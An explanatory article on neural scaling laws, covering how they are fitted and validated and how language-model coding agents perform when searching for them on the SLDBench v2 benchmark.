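# Using Language-Model Agents to Discover Neural Scaling Laws

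## What is a neural scaling law, and why is finding one slow work?

A neural scaling law is a formula that predicts a neural network's performance from quantities such as its size, the amount of training data and the computation used to train it. Researchers fit the formula to a set of small training runs, called pilot runs, and then use it to predict the result of a much larger target run. Scaling laws matter most for large language models, because a developer can usually afford to train the largest model only once and must choose its size and training data beforehand.

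Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) gave neural scaling laws their present form in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the error fell along smooth curves as size, data or computation grew. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) revised the formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and reached quite different advice on how large a model to train. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling in *(Mis)Fitting* and found that many later papers use one of these two formulas or adapt it to a new question.

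### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The training loss is the average, over all positions, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to that token. A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the true token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39. A loss of 2.58 is equivalent to guessing among about 13 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.94 to guessing among about 7.

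N usually stands for the number of parameters, D for the number of training tokens, and C for compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in the training run. For a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, C is about 6ND. Reading one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this estimate with a fuller count for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two never differed by more than about 10%.

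### The 2022 formula, term by term

Hoffmann and colleagues proposed this formula for the final loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because natural text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite number of tokens. The shape of the equation, a constant plus two power laws, is its functional form. The five constants E, A, α, B and β come from fitting that form to pilot runs. In 2022 the fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. A later replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), could not recover these values from reconstructed data.

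With those constants anyone can work out a prediction on a pocket calculator:

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.354 | 0.536 | 2.58 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |

The 70-billion-parameter run takes 4,900 times the compute of the 1-billion-parameter run, and its loss is 0.64 lower. Returns diminish because the exponents are small. Halving the parameter penalty takes about 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the data penalty takes about 12 times as many tokens.

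Such a formula helps in choosing a model's size for a given compute budget, as the 280-billion-parameter row shows. That row has the size and token count of Gopher, an earlier model from the same laboratory. Its compute is close to that of the 70-billion-parameter run, but the formula predicts a higher loss because Gopher had far too many parameters for its 300 billion tokens. Using three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, which did better than Gopher on nearly every task they measured. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%.

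### Why a good fit is not yet a good prediction

*SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI systems that search for scaling laws, measures a law's error with the normalised error, which is the sum of the squared prediction errors on the target runs divided by the sum of the squared distances of the true outcomes from their mean. R² is one minus the normalised error. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the law does no better than predicting their mean outcome for every target run.

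Suppose three target runs end with losses of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4. Their mean is 2.2, and the squared distances from it add up to 0.08. A law that predicts 2.05, 2.20 and 2.35 has a total squared error of 0.005, so its normalised error is about 0.06 and its R² is about 0.94. A law that predicts 2.3, 2.4 and 2.5 has a total squared error of 0.14, so its normalised error is 1.75 and its R² is −0.75, even though it ranks the three runs correctly and misses none of them by more than 15%. R² penalises errors heavily when the target losses are close together, so it is not interchangeable with the percentage errors that many papers report.

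Either measure has to be computed on the target runs, because a scaling law is useful only for extrapolation, or prediction outside the range of the fitted data. Two formulas can agree closely within that range and diverge beyond it. With unlimited data, the 2022 formula reduces to E plus the parameter penalty, and its loss falls from 2.46 at 100 million parameters to 2.04 at 1 billion. A pure power law with no constant E, drawn through the same two endpoints, stays within about 0.03 of the 2022 formula between them. At 100 billion parameters, the 2022 formula gives 1.76 and the pure power law gives 1.41, which is below E, the lowest loss the 2022 formula allows for any model. With a little noise in the pilot runs, a researcher could hardly tell the two formulas apart without doing a larger run.

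The same thing happens with real data. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted one law for learning rate and batch size from 2,048 different starting points, using the 12% of its data that took the least compute. The fits settled into many separate solutions, and those with low error on the low-compute runs did not reliably have low error on the high-compute ones. Across eight kinds of scaling problem, fits to the lower-compute half of the available runs had an average R² of 0.32 on the target runs, compared with 0.61 for fits to the higher-compute half. Luck in the choice of runs also matters. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (Jha, Onuţu and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same functional form to two different sets of four runs, and one set nearly reproduced the law fitted to all 14 runs while the other clearly missed it.

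Sometimes the functional form itself is misspecified, meaning that no choice of constants makes it match reality. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in the second part of *Predictable Scale*, argue that this is true of the 2022 form. It uses one B and one β for models of every size, but in their data the benefit of extra tokens depended on model size. Fitting it therefore produces an average that works well for mid-sized models and less well for the smallest and largest. On target runs outside the fitted range, including one with a 25.1-billion-parameter model, the 2022 form's average error was 2.68%, against 0.50% for their own formula, Farseer. An error of 2.68% is about as large as the gap between the Chinchilla and Gopher rows in the table above, so a developer choosing between those two designs would want to know whether both predictions err in the same direction.

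### The procedure by hand

Finding a scaling law begins with choosing variables, and even the number of parameters can be counted in more than one way. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the part of the model that turns tokens into lists of numbers, because the curves were cleaner without them. Hoffmann and colleagues included them. When Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer refitted one public set of training runs both ways, the resulting laws differed substantially, and the difference grew with scale.

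The next step is to train pilot models that span orders of magnitude in model size or data. Each run needs its own suitable settings, especially a learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and a schedule for lowering it. Much of the disagreement between the 2020 and 2022 laws comes from this stage. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule length for all their models, many of which had fewer than 100 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run, after finding that a schedule more than 25% too long clearly worsened the result, and most of their models had more than 500 million parameters. Under the 2020 law, a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as many tokens, whereas under the 2022 law both should grow to about 3.2 times their original size.

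Then someone has to guess the functional form. Kaplan and colleagues started from the behaviour they expected of any reasonable law, and Hoffmann and colleagues started from a textbook decomposition of prediction error. This step can take a lot of manual work, as it did for Farseer. Li, Zheng and colleagues subtracted the losses of neighbouring runs that differed only in the amount of data, which cancels every term that does not depend on data. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the differences fell on straight lines, which indicates a power law, but the slope and height of the line changed with model size. They then tried combinations of simple transformations (identity, logarithm, power) and chose the one with the smallest remaining error. The resulting law has nine constants, compared with five in the 2022 form.

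Fitting the constants is a numerical search. Hoffmann and colleagues minimised the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few odd runs cannot dominate the fit. This kind of search can get stuck on a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall, so they repeated it from a grid of starting points and kept the best result. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer varied the starting points, the error measure, the search algorithm and the choice of checkpoints (snapshots of a model partway through training), and found that each choice could change the fitted law. More than half of the papers in their survey give little or no information about their fitting method.

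The last step, testing the law on larger runs, is where practice is weakest. Even Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, Chinchilla and Gopher, and no tests at intermediate scales. They also noticed a slight curvature in their data, which made projections from the smallest models differ from those from larger ones, and left it for future work. Most of the papers in the survey do not report any meaningful validation of their law, and only 13 of the 51 trained a model above 2 billion parameters. There is also no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a law can be extrapolated.

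A law found in this way holds for one setting, so researchers have to start again for each new one. For example, a mixture-of-experts model divides part of the network into many sub-networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token, so its formula has to include the number of experts. Other laws cover the size of the vocabulary (how many distinct tokens the model knows), the mixture of sources in the training data, or the best learning rate and batch size (how much text the model processes between adjustments). For each of these, Li, Li and colleagues took ten functional forms from a public leaderboard, fitted them to all the available pilot results and tested them on held-out target runs. They scored each fit by R², counting values below −1 as −1.

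| Setting | Pilot results | One of the ten forms | R² on target runs, worst to best form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts (K experts) | 193 | c + B/(N^α K^β) | 0.74 to 0.90 |
| Vocabulary size V | 1,080 | c + A V^b N^e D^g | 0.77 to 0.99 |
| Data mixing (share r of each source) | 504 | a + b/(r + ε), with separate constants for each source | −0.81 to 1.00 |
| Learning rate and batch size | 2,702 | exponential of a quadratic in the logarithms of learning rate, batch size, N and D | −0.99 to 0.75 |

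The four formulas have little in common, so experience with one setting is of limited help in guessing the formula for the next. In the last row, even with 2,702 pilot results to fit, five of the ten forms predicted the target runs worse than simply using the average of those runs would have.

Developers also repeat this work within a single setting. The technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes pilot runs to find the learning rate and batch size for one model family, using models of about 5 and 10 billion parameters trained on 100 to 600 billion tokens. The developers found only one public report with an explicit formula for the learning rate. That formula gave 1.6 × 10^-4, or roughly 3.2 × 10^-4 after a crude correction for a different schedule, while their own fit gave 5.1 × 10^-4. Their result depended strongly on the functional form and on the text they used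 to measure the loss.

### What the pilot runs cost

The 2022 law is based on more than 400 training runs, with models from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and between 5 and 500 billion tokens. Later studies used more runs. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 3,700 models on about 100 trillion tokens in total for the first part of *Predictable Scale*, whose law gives only the best learning rate and batch size. This took nearly a million hours on Nvidia H800 processors, which they value at over $1 million. Farseer took about 1,000 models and 3 million processor-hours. Li, Li and colleagues estimate that fitting and verifying a law in industry costs on the order of a million dollars, before the developer spends anything on the model it wants.

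Some laws cost less to find. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) reports over 450 runs for about $10,000, though its own figures of 3,000 processor-hours at $2 each come to $6,000. The important measure is compute relative to the target run, which can be high even in a small project. For a family of chemistry models, *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports 4,760 processor-hours for the scaling laws and 5,344 for training the 1.8-billion-parameter model. Fitting the laws on a full grid of model sizes and data amounts would have taken about ten times as much compute.

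Some of the compute used to find a scaling law is wasted. The standard design is a grid of training runs covering every combination of model size, amount of data and learning rate. As Jha and colleagues point out, a law for the best achievable loss uses only the best run at each level of compute, so most of the grid goes unused. Algorithms that choose the pilot runs one at a time can avoid much of this waste.

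### Which steps an agent could take over

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, writing and running code and acting on the results. Guessing the functional form and fitting its constants suit it best, because both need only results from finished training runs and an ordinary computer. The computation is trivial compared with training. In one of the most demanding cases that Li, Li and colleagues tried, refitting a law from 64 starting points took 1.1 seconds on average. The slow part for a researcher is thinking of the next form to try, and an agent can try many. Meng and colleagues report that an earlier agent of this kind, SLDAgent, found laws that extrapolated better than established laws devised by humans on the problems it was tested on.

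An agent could also choose the pilot runs, deciding after each result which experiment to run next and when to stop. This task is hard to separate from guessing the formula, because which run is informative depends on which formulas are still plausible, and distinguishing them often takes a large run. With access to a cluster, an agent could also write the training code and launch the runs. That would save the researcher time, but it would reduce processor-hours only if the agent chose fewer or smaller runs than a person would.

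An agent can test its law on a holdout, data that it keeps out of the fitting. But if nobody has trained a model near the target scale, the only real test is to train one, which takes the same amount of compute whether a person or an agent runs it. People also still have to choose what to predict and decide how much compute a given level of accuracy is worth. Meng and colleagues therefore report prediction error and compute use separately, since combining them at any fixed rate would build in one practitioner's preference.

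## How does an agent turn finished experiments into a law?

In the passive setting, an agent receives the results of all the pilot runs at the start and must find a law that predicts the results of larger runs. Meng and colleagues supply the pilot results as a table with one row per run. Some columns hold the features, which are choices such as the number of parameters, the number of tokens or the learning rate. One column holds the target, which is the result the law should predict, such as the final loss. Another names the run's group, a series of experiments that share a context, such as an architecture or training objective. The law must have the same functional form for every group, but its constants may differ.

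In this benchmark, the agent has to deliver a program called law.py, which contains a function that takes a run's features and group and returns a prediction. The agent also writes an explanation. A separate program then applies the function to target runs whose results the agent never saw, and calculates R².

### The loop

The agent usually begins by writing code to inspect the table. It can check each feature's range, which features vary together, and the shape of the loss curve on logarithmic axes. If the curve flattens instead of staying straight, the law needs a constant added to the power law. The agent then writes a functional form as code, leaves its constants unspecified, and passes it to a numerical optimiser, which searches for the values that minimise the error.

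The agent cannot see the target runs, so it needs to test its law on some of its own runs. Holding out the largest runs is better than holding out a random sample, which would mostly test interpolation because nearly every run in it would have larger and smaller neighbours in the fitted data. In an example from ordinary research, *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) holds out the runs in the top 25% of training compute and fits the law to the rest.

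The agent uses the errors on the holdout to decide what to revise. If the errors on the large runs all have the same sign, the curve probably has the wrong shape. If the errors have opposite signs for two architectures, the architectures may need separate constants. The agent changes the formula or the fitting code and tries again. Once it settles on a form, it can refit the constants to the whole table and submit the result.

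### An example with six runs

Suppose a developer has trained two architectures, A and B, on three amounts of data each. The losses here are invented.

| Architecture | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 16 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 2.51 | 2.25 |
| B | 3.60 | 2.79 | 2.41 |

The agent sets aside the two runs with 16 billion tokens and fits its laws to the other four. D is the number of tokens in billions, and a subscript g marks a constant that has a separate value for each architecture.

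| Law | Constants | Largest error on the four fitted runs | Prediction for A (true: 2.25) | Prediction for B (true: 2.41) | R² on the two held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A / D^α | 2 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 2.13 | −6.2 |
| A_g / D^(α_g) | 4 | 0 | 2.10 | 2.16 | −5.6 |
| E + A_g / D^α | 4 | 0 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 0.92 |

The first law ignores the architecture, so its predictions for the fitted runs are too high for A and too low for B. The agent's first revision gives each architecture its own power law. This fits those runs perfectly, but the two held-out predictions are hardly better and still too low. That suggests a floor, like the constant E in the 2022 formula.

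The agent assumes that both architectures have the same floor E and the same exponent α, because adding a separate floor for each would mean fitting three constants per architecture with only two runs. The four runs then determine the four constants exactly, with E = 2.08 and α = 0.55, and the held-out predictions are close. The second and third laws both have four constants and fit the four runs perfectly, so the agent could not have chosen between them by fitting error alone.

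Refitting the third law to all six runs gives E = 2.02 and α = 0.51, and the refitted law is within 0.01 of every run. But with three runs per architecture, the agent could now also give each architecture its own floor and exponent, and that law passes through all six points. At 1,024 billion tokens, the version with shared constants predicts losses of 2.05 for A and 2.06 for B. The version with separate constants predicts 2.00 and 2.11, which would look like a clear reason to choose A. Six runs are too few to determine which version is right. The two held-out runs are also no longer an independent test, because the agent used them to choose the formula.

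### Variables and shared constants

The example involved all three decisions that Meng and colleagues leave to the agent: which variables enter the law, which constants the groups share, and how to fit them.

Adding variables or terms makes a law more flexible but can make it extrapolate much worse. Li and colleagues tested ten formulas for learning rate and batch size in *Spend Less, Fit Better*. One of them, the exponential of a quadratic in the logarithms, has 15 constants and an average R² of 0.61 on the target runs. Another adds five terms to the same expression, so it can fit the pilot results at least as well, but its average R² on the target runs is −0.88. One of the added terms is a multiple of log D − log N. The formula already contains log D and log N separately, so no amount of data could determine that term's coefficient.

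Formulas that look different can express the same law. Four of the ten leaderboard entries for mixture-of-experts models are the same law in different notation, and all four have an R² of 0.83. An agent that does not simplify its formulas can spend many attempts rewriting one law.

Sharing constants helps when each group has few runs, as in the example, but it can also carry a mistake from one group to all the others. Meng and colleagues describe such a case in a task about vision models. The table covers 22 groups, each with one architecture trained with one of two objectives, and the law has to predict the error in dividing images into labelled regions. An agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had also chosen its own data in this run, had eight results in each of four groups and only two in each of 14 others. It submitted the law E_g + A_g / D^0.05, where D is the number of training samples.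 Each group had its own E and A, but all shared the exponent 0.05.

Two results are just enough to determine E and A once the exponent is fixed. The law therefore matched the data in those 14 groups exactly, and the agent could not tell from the fitting error whether the exponent was right for them. R² on the target runs was −10.8, and the 14 groups accounted for 96.4% of the squared error. With a few larger runs in those groups, the agent could have checked whether the exponent applied there.

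### Why the fit matters as much as the formula

An agent judges a formula by its error after fitting, so a bad fit can lead it to reject a good formula. Bad fits are easy to get because the search for the constants can get stuck before reaching the best solution. BFGS, a standard search method, starts from a guess and moves towards lower error, using the slope of the error at each step and a running estimate of its curvature. To reduce the risk of getting stuck, Hoffmann and colleagues used a grid of 4,500 starting points.

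In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) tested how well this works on four published sets of training runs. With 3,125 starting points, the fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible value. More starting points usually helped, but on the runs behind Llama 3, Meta's language model, a grid of 32 points gave a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

Constants that fit the data about equally well can give very different extrapolations. Mlodozeniec and Frei searched for constants that fitted at least as well as the standard result, then extrapolated the resulting laws to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The most optimistic and most pessimistic laws differed in the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Better optimisation would remove only part of this disagreement. In a synthetic example, two laws were both within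 1% of the lowest possible fitting error and still differed by a factor of 74.6. A higher floor with a steeper exponent can look almost the same over the fitted range as a lower floor with a shallower one.

Their own algorithm replaces the starting points with a search over the whole range of allowed constants. It first rewrites the law so that raising any constant can only raise the predictions for the fitted runs. Then it takes a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for every constant. Setting all the constants to their lower limits gives the lowest prediction that any law in the box can make for a given run, and setting them all to their upper limits gives the highest. If the true loss lies outside this interval, every law in the box must miss it by at least its distance from the interval. Combining these distances over all runs gives a minimum error for the box. The algorithm discards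 the box if this minimum is higher than the error of the best law found so far, and otherwise splits it in two and repeats the calculation. It stops when no remaining box could improve on the best law by more than a chosen tolerance.

A related search finds the range of predictions for a target run across all nearly optimal laws. An agent that reported this range with its law would give a developer much more information than a single number. The guarantee holds only for the chosen functional form and limits, so it does not protect against misspecification.

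Limits on the constants matter in ordinary fitting too, because they keep the optimiser away from absurd values. But a constant that ends up exactly at its limit is a sign that the data do not determine it. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, separate fits for four model sizes gave values of 20.00, 1.67, 1.46 and 0.05 for one constant. The round 20.00 looks like a limit, and the spread suggests that the runs barely constrain this constant.

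The error measure is another choice. Hoffmann and colleagues set the threshold of their Huber loss so low that it treats a miss of more than about 0.1% as large. Meng and colleagues use a similar measure, called soft L1, for the fixed power-law fit with which they compare the agents. That fit also limits the constants and uses several starting points. As a further safeguard, it restricts every prediction to the range of values in the pilot results, but this means it can never predict a loss below the best one observed. An agent that writes its own fitting code can drop this rule.

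### From symbolic regression to a coding agent

Symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a table of numbers, is much older than language models. Classical programs represent a formula as a tree, with operations such as addition or exponentiation at the branching points and variables and constants at the tips. Genetic programming, the most common method, starts with many trees, changes them at random, swaps branches between them and keeps the ones that fit best. PySR is a widely used program that works this way. Such a search needs no theory of the subject, but it also doesn't take into account that loss should fall as a model grows, and the number of possible trees is enormous.

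Evolutionary program search keeps the cycle of variation and selection but uses a language model to make the changes. The model receives earlier programs with their scores and writes a new version, which an automatic evaluator then scores. SLDAgent uses this method, and according to Meng and colleagues, it starts with a power law and the BFGS optimiser and evolves both the formula and the program that fits it. This design is sensible given the fitting problems above, because a poor score can come from either part and a search that edits only the formula could not repair the optimiser.

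In the usual version of evolutionary search, the only feedback the model gets on a program is its official score. The model cannot plot the errors or test an idea on part of the data. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) instead uses agents that persist through the search and can run their own experiments between official evaluations.

*SR-Scientist* (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2025) does something similar for scientific equations in general. Its agent has two tools. The first lets it run any code on the data, for example to calculate correlations or examine the errors of its last equation. The second takes an equation with blanks for the constants, fits them with BFGS and returns the error. The agent works for up to 40 sessions of up to 25 turns each. Each new session begins with the best equations so far, which are stored in an "experience buffer".

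They tested it on 129 synthetic problems from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science, designed so that a model could not recall the equation from its training data. The table gives the percentage of problems on which an equation predicted the test values to within 1%, ignoring the worst 5% of predictions. Each column shows results for one of three openly available models from 2025. LLM-SR is an earlier system in which the language model only proposes equations.

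| System | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Coder-480B | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-SR | 28.2 | 41.1 | 35.9 |
| SR-Scientist | 63.6 | 49.1 | 48.3 |
| SR-Scientist without data analysis | 35.7 | 41.1 | 46.5 |
| SR-Scientist without the experience buffer | 57.4 | 35.7 | 37.2 |

PySR, which uses no language model, reached 29.5%, slightly more than LLM-SR with GPT-OSS-120B. So a language model that only proposes formulas is not necessarily better than a classical search. GPT-OSS-120B did more than twice as well once it could examine the data and decide what to do next. The benefit of examining the data varied by model, though. GPT-OSS-120B tended to write its own analysis of the errors and lost 28 percentage points without the data tool, while GLM-4.5-Air, which mostly used the tool for simple statistics, lost less than two.

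Accurate predictions rarely meant that the agent had found the true equation. The best version of SR-Scientist recovered it in under 8% of the problems. This is a reason to treat a scaling law, for which nobody knows a true equation, as a tool for prediction and not as an explanation of why models improve.

The least restricted design is a general coding agent in a terminal. Meng and colleagues tested eight combinations of a model with a command-line program, either Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI. The agent gets two processors, 4 gigabytes of memory, no internet access and one hour. The instructions name the features and the target but suggest no formula, and the agent can write any analysis or optimiser. When given all the results, all eight systems had a higher median R² than the fixed power-law fit. But the agent has to decide for itself whether to set aside the largest runs or start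 its optimiser from more than one point, steps that a pipeline like SLDAgent can build in.

### Why long searches stall

Giving an agent more time helps only up to a point. When Xia and colleagues kept the total number of model calls at about 1,000, longer sessions improved the results up to 25 turns but not beyond. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (October 2026), Tan, Zhou and colleagues traced this kind of stall to the history that an agent accumulates. They studied agents that repeatedly edit a program and receive a score. The four tasks were two optimisation puzzles, a low-level program for a simulated processor, and a script for training a small language model.

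Their remedy, which they call forgetting, deletes the agent's conversation and all its earlier programs except the best one, then has a new agent continue from that program. To test it, they took searches that had stalled on one of the puzzles and continued each one both with and without forgetting, for 30 more proposals per agent. The figures are averages of three repeats.

| Stalled search | Gain if it continues | Gain after forgetting | Cost if it continues | Cost after forgetting |
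|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% | $6.66 | $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% | $27.51 | $13.97 |
| Four agents that see each other's programs | 1.4% | 9.2% | $24.67 | $15.32 |

Forgetting takes less compute because the model doesn't have to process a long conversation at every turn. The gains varied between repeats, with a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points for the team of four, so the exact ranking of the three setups is uncertain. Forgetting helped on all four tasks, though. Of 36 resets, 32 led to a new best program in the next round, and the first reset usually brought the largest improvement.

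The logs record how the searches stalled. Before the first reset on the same puzzle, the team's typical edit shrank from about 150 lines to 30, and its reasoning from about 28,000 tokens per proposal to 7,000. On the processor task, single agents produced no new program in 532 of 763 turns, which used about two thirds of the money. In all but one of those turns, the agent read at most one file, changed nothing and declared that it had reached a plateau. One agent declared 1,710 processor cycles a practical limit, but it later got down to 1,644, and a team with forgetting reached 1,077.

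These experiments delete the conversation and the old programs together, so we cannot tell which one causes the trouble. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) also starts fresh sessions, but each one keeps all the files from the last. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), new agents can consult a database of past attempts. SR-Scientist passes on only its best equations, and two of the three models in the table above did much worse when they had to start each session from nothing. All four designs drop the old conversation and keep at least the best result, but it is still unclear how much else to keep.

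None of the four tasks that Tan and colleagues used involved fitting a scaling law. The closest was the training script, where the team with forgetting improved on a single agent by about 2%. A faster program is faster no matter how many others the agent tried first, but the more formulas an agent tests on a small set of held-out runs, the more likely it is that one does well by chance. An agent that deletes its history should therefore at least keep count of the formulas it has tested on those runs.

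## How accurate are agents' laws when all the data are supplied?

Meng and colleagues repeat the claim that SLDAgent's laws extrapolate better than human-derived ones. The evidence comes from the eight scaling problems of SLDBench, the first benchmark for this task. This evidence covers only one system, and the result depends on which human laws that system was compared with. SLDBench v2, which appeared in October 2026, tests general coding agents on more problems, but it compares them with an automatic power-law fit instead of laws devised by experts. It is also not an independent check, because Haowei Lin is an author of both benchmarks.

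### How the benchmark selects its problems

Meng and colleagues collected 127 scenarios, or tables of results, from public papers, code repositories and training logs. The outcomes to predict include a protein language model's loss and accuracy on a reading test. They kept the 60 scenarios that would also work in the active setting, where an agent pays for each result. Each needed at least 40 pilot results, with prices that differed by a factor of 20 or more, and target runs that were typically more expensive than the pilot runs, where target prices were known. They then dropped every scenario on which a standard power-law fit scored an R² above 0.8 on the target runs, which left 30.

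The 30 tasks come from 14 sources and contain 266,183 pilot results and 72,909 hidden target results. The smallest task, on machine translation, has 40 pilot results, and the largest has 118,480. One training run can contribute several results, so there are fewer runs than results. Depending on the task, the median target run uses between 1.9 and 218 times as much compute as the median pilot run, and 7.4 times is typical. The largest pilot runs are closer to the targets, so many tasks test a fairly short extrapolation.

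### The law that the agents have to beat

The standard fit, which Meng and colleagues call the reference law, has this form for a group g:

f_g(x) = E_g + Σ_j A_(g,j) (1 + |x_j|)^(−α_(g,j))

Each feature x_j, such as the number of parameters or tokens, contributes its own power law, and E_g is a constant. With parameters and tokens as the features, this is almost the 2022 formula with separate constants for each group. "Standard" is a fair description because Mlodozeniec and Frei call that family of formulas arguably the most popular choice for fitting scaling laws. The constants A and α can be negative, so the same form can describe accuracy that rises with scale.

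A program fits the constants to the pilot results alone, with the soft L1 error and the several starting points mentioned earlier.

An expert would not use this law for every task. Each term can only rise or only fall as its feature grows, so the law cannot describe an optimum in the middle of the range. For example, one task varies the learning rate and batch size, and loss is normally lowest at an intermediate learning rate.

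The law also needs one constant for each group, plus two for each feature in that group. One task has 5,575 groups and two features, so the law would need 27,875 constants, more than the task's 25,210 pilot results. When a group has too few results, the program uses a simplified fit or pools the groups. An agent can instead choose which constants the groups share.

The rule that keeps predictions within the range of the pilot results also limits the reference law's accuracy. If a task has a single group and every target run beats every pilot run, the most accurate prediction the law can make for each target run is the best pilot result. Because that prediction is the same for every run, its R² cannot be above 0.

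### What the eight systems achieved

Each system attempted each of the 30 tasks three times, or 90 runs per system. The median R² in the table leaves out runs without a valid score, but the percentages count them as failures. For the last column, Meng and colleagues took the highest R² from the three attempts at each task, then the median across tasks.

| System | Median R² | Runs above 0 (%) | Runs above 0.5 (%) | Runs above 0.9 (%) | Best of three |
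|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.753 | 85.6 | 70.0 | 18.9 | 0.790 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.751 | 96.7 | 80.0 | 26.7 | 0.818 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 0.746 | 92.2 | 74.4 | 20.0 | 0.798 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.742 | 83.3 | 72.2 | 18.9 | 0.768 |
| Hy4-Preview | 0.737 | 94.4 | 80.0 | 23.3 | 0.797 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.728 | 86.7 | 64.4 | 15.6 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.728 | 85.6 | 70.0 | 20.0 | 0.774 |
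| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.723 | 84.4 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 0.749 |
| Reference law | 0.455 | – | 50.0 | 0 | – |

Every system's median is 0.27 to 0.30 higher than the reference law's median. The reference law's 0% in the 0.9 column is meaningless because Meng and colleagues removed every task on which it scored above 0.8.

The systems' median scores are within 0.03 of each other, too close to rank. Their failure rates differ more. Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest median, but 14.4% of its runs predicted no better than the mean of the target runs or produced no valid score, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. This difference may matter more than the median to a developer who runs an agent once and relies on the answer. Across all eight systems, 11.4% of runs failed in this way and 19.3% scored above 0.9.

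The best-of-three scores are higher, but only someone who already knows the target results can pick the best attempt. Letting the agent choose would probably raise scores less, judging by *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In that study, GPT-5.4-mini made 20 attempts at each of 118 scientific problems and then chose among its own formulas. Going from 5 attempts to 20 raised the best formula's accuracy score by 4.5 points out of 100, but raised the chosen formula's score by less than 2.

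### What an R² of 0.75 means in practice

A law's root mean square error is √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of the target outcomes. The agents' median R² of 0.75 therefore means an error of half a standard deviation, about a third smaller than the reference law's error of 0.74 standard deviations (R² = 0.455). The size of these errors in loss or accuracy depends on how widely the target runs vary.

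One example is the task of dividing images into labelled regions, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro failed badly when it chose its own data. The outcome is an error rate between 0 and 1, and Meng and colleagues' results for that run imply a standard deviation of about 0.036 across the 58 target runs. A law with an R² of 0.75 would typically miss by 0.018. The error rates are above 0.5, so this is a relative error of less than 4%.

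The agents' laws are probably accurate enough to be useful. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) surveyed experiments that compared two versions of a model and found no widely adopted change with an effect below 4%. Training the same model again from a different random start can change the result by up to 3.5%. The paper concludes that an error of about 4% is the best one should expect or require of a scaling law, and that a law with an error of up to 20% can still settle many design choices.

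The same R² can also correspond to a much larger error. If the final losses on a task had a standard deviation of 0.3, an R² of 0.75 would mean a typical error of 0.15. The losses that the 2022 formula gives for the Chinchilla and Gopher designs differ by only 0.05, so a law with that error would be of little use for choosing between them.

A good prediction can likewise have a low R². In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of image model. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and MaMMUT also learns to write them. They fitted a law for each kind to runs of up to 2.5 × 10^20 FLOPs and predicted the accuracy of three larger runs on ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs. R² in the table is calculated from their published figures.

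| Model | Measured accuracy (%) | Predicted accuracy (%) | Typical error (points) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.1, 76.6, 78.4 | 74.7, 75.3, 77.3 | 1.3 | −0.66 |
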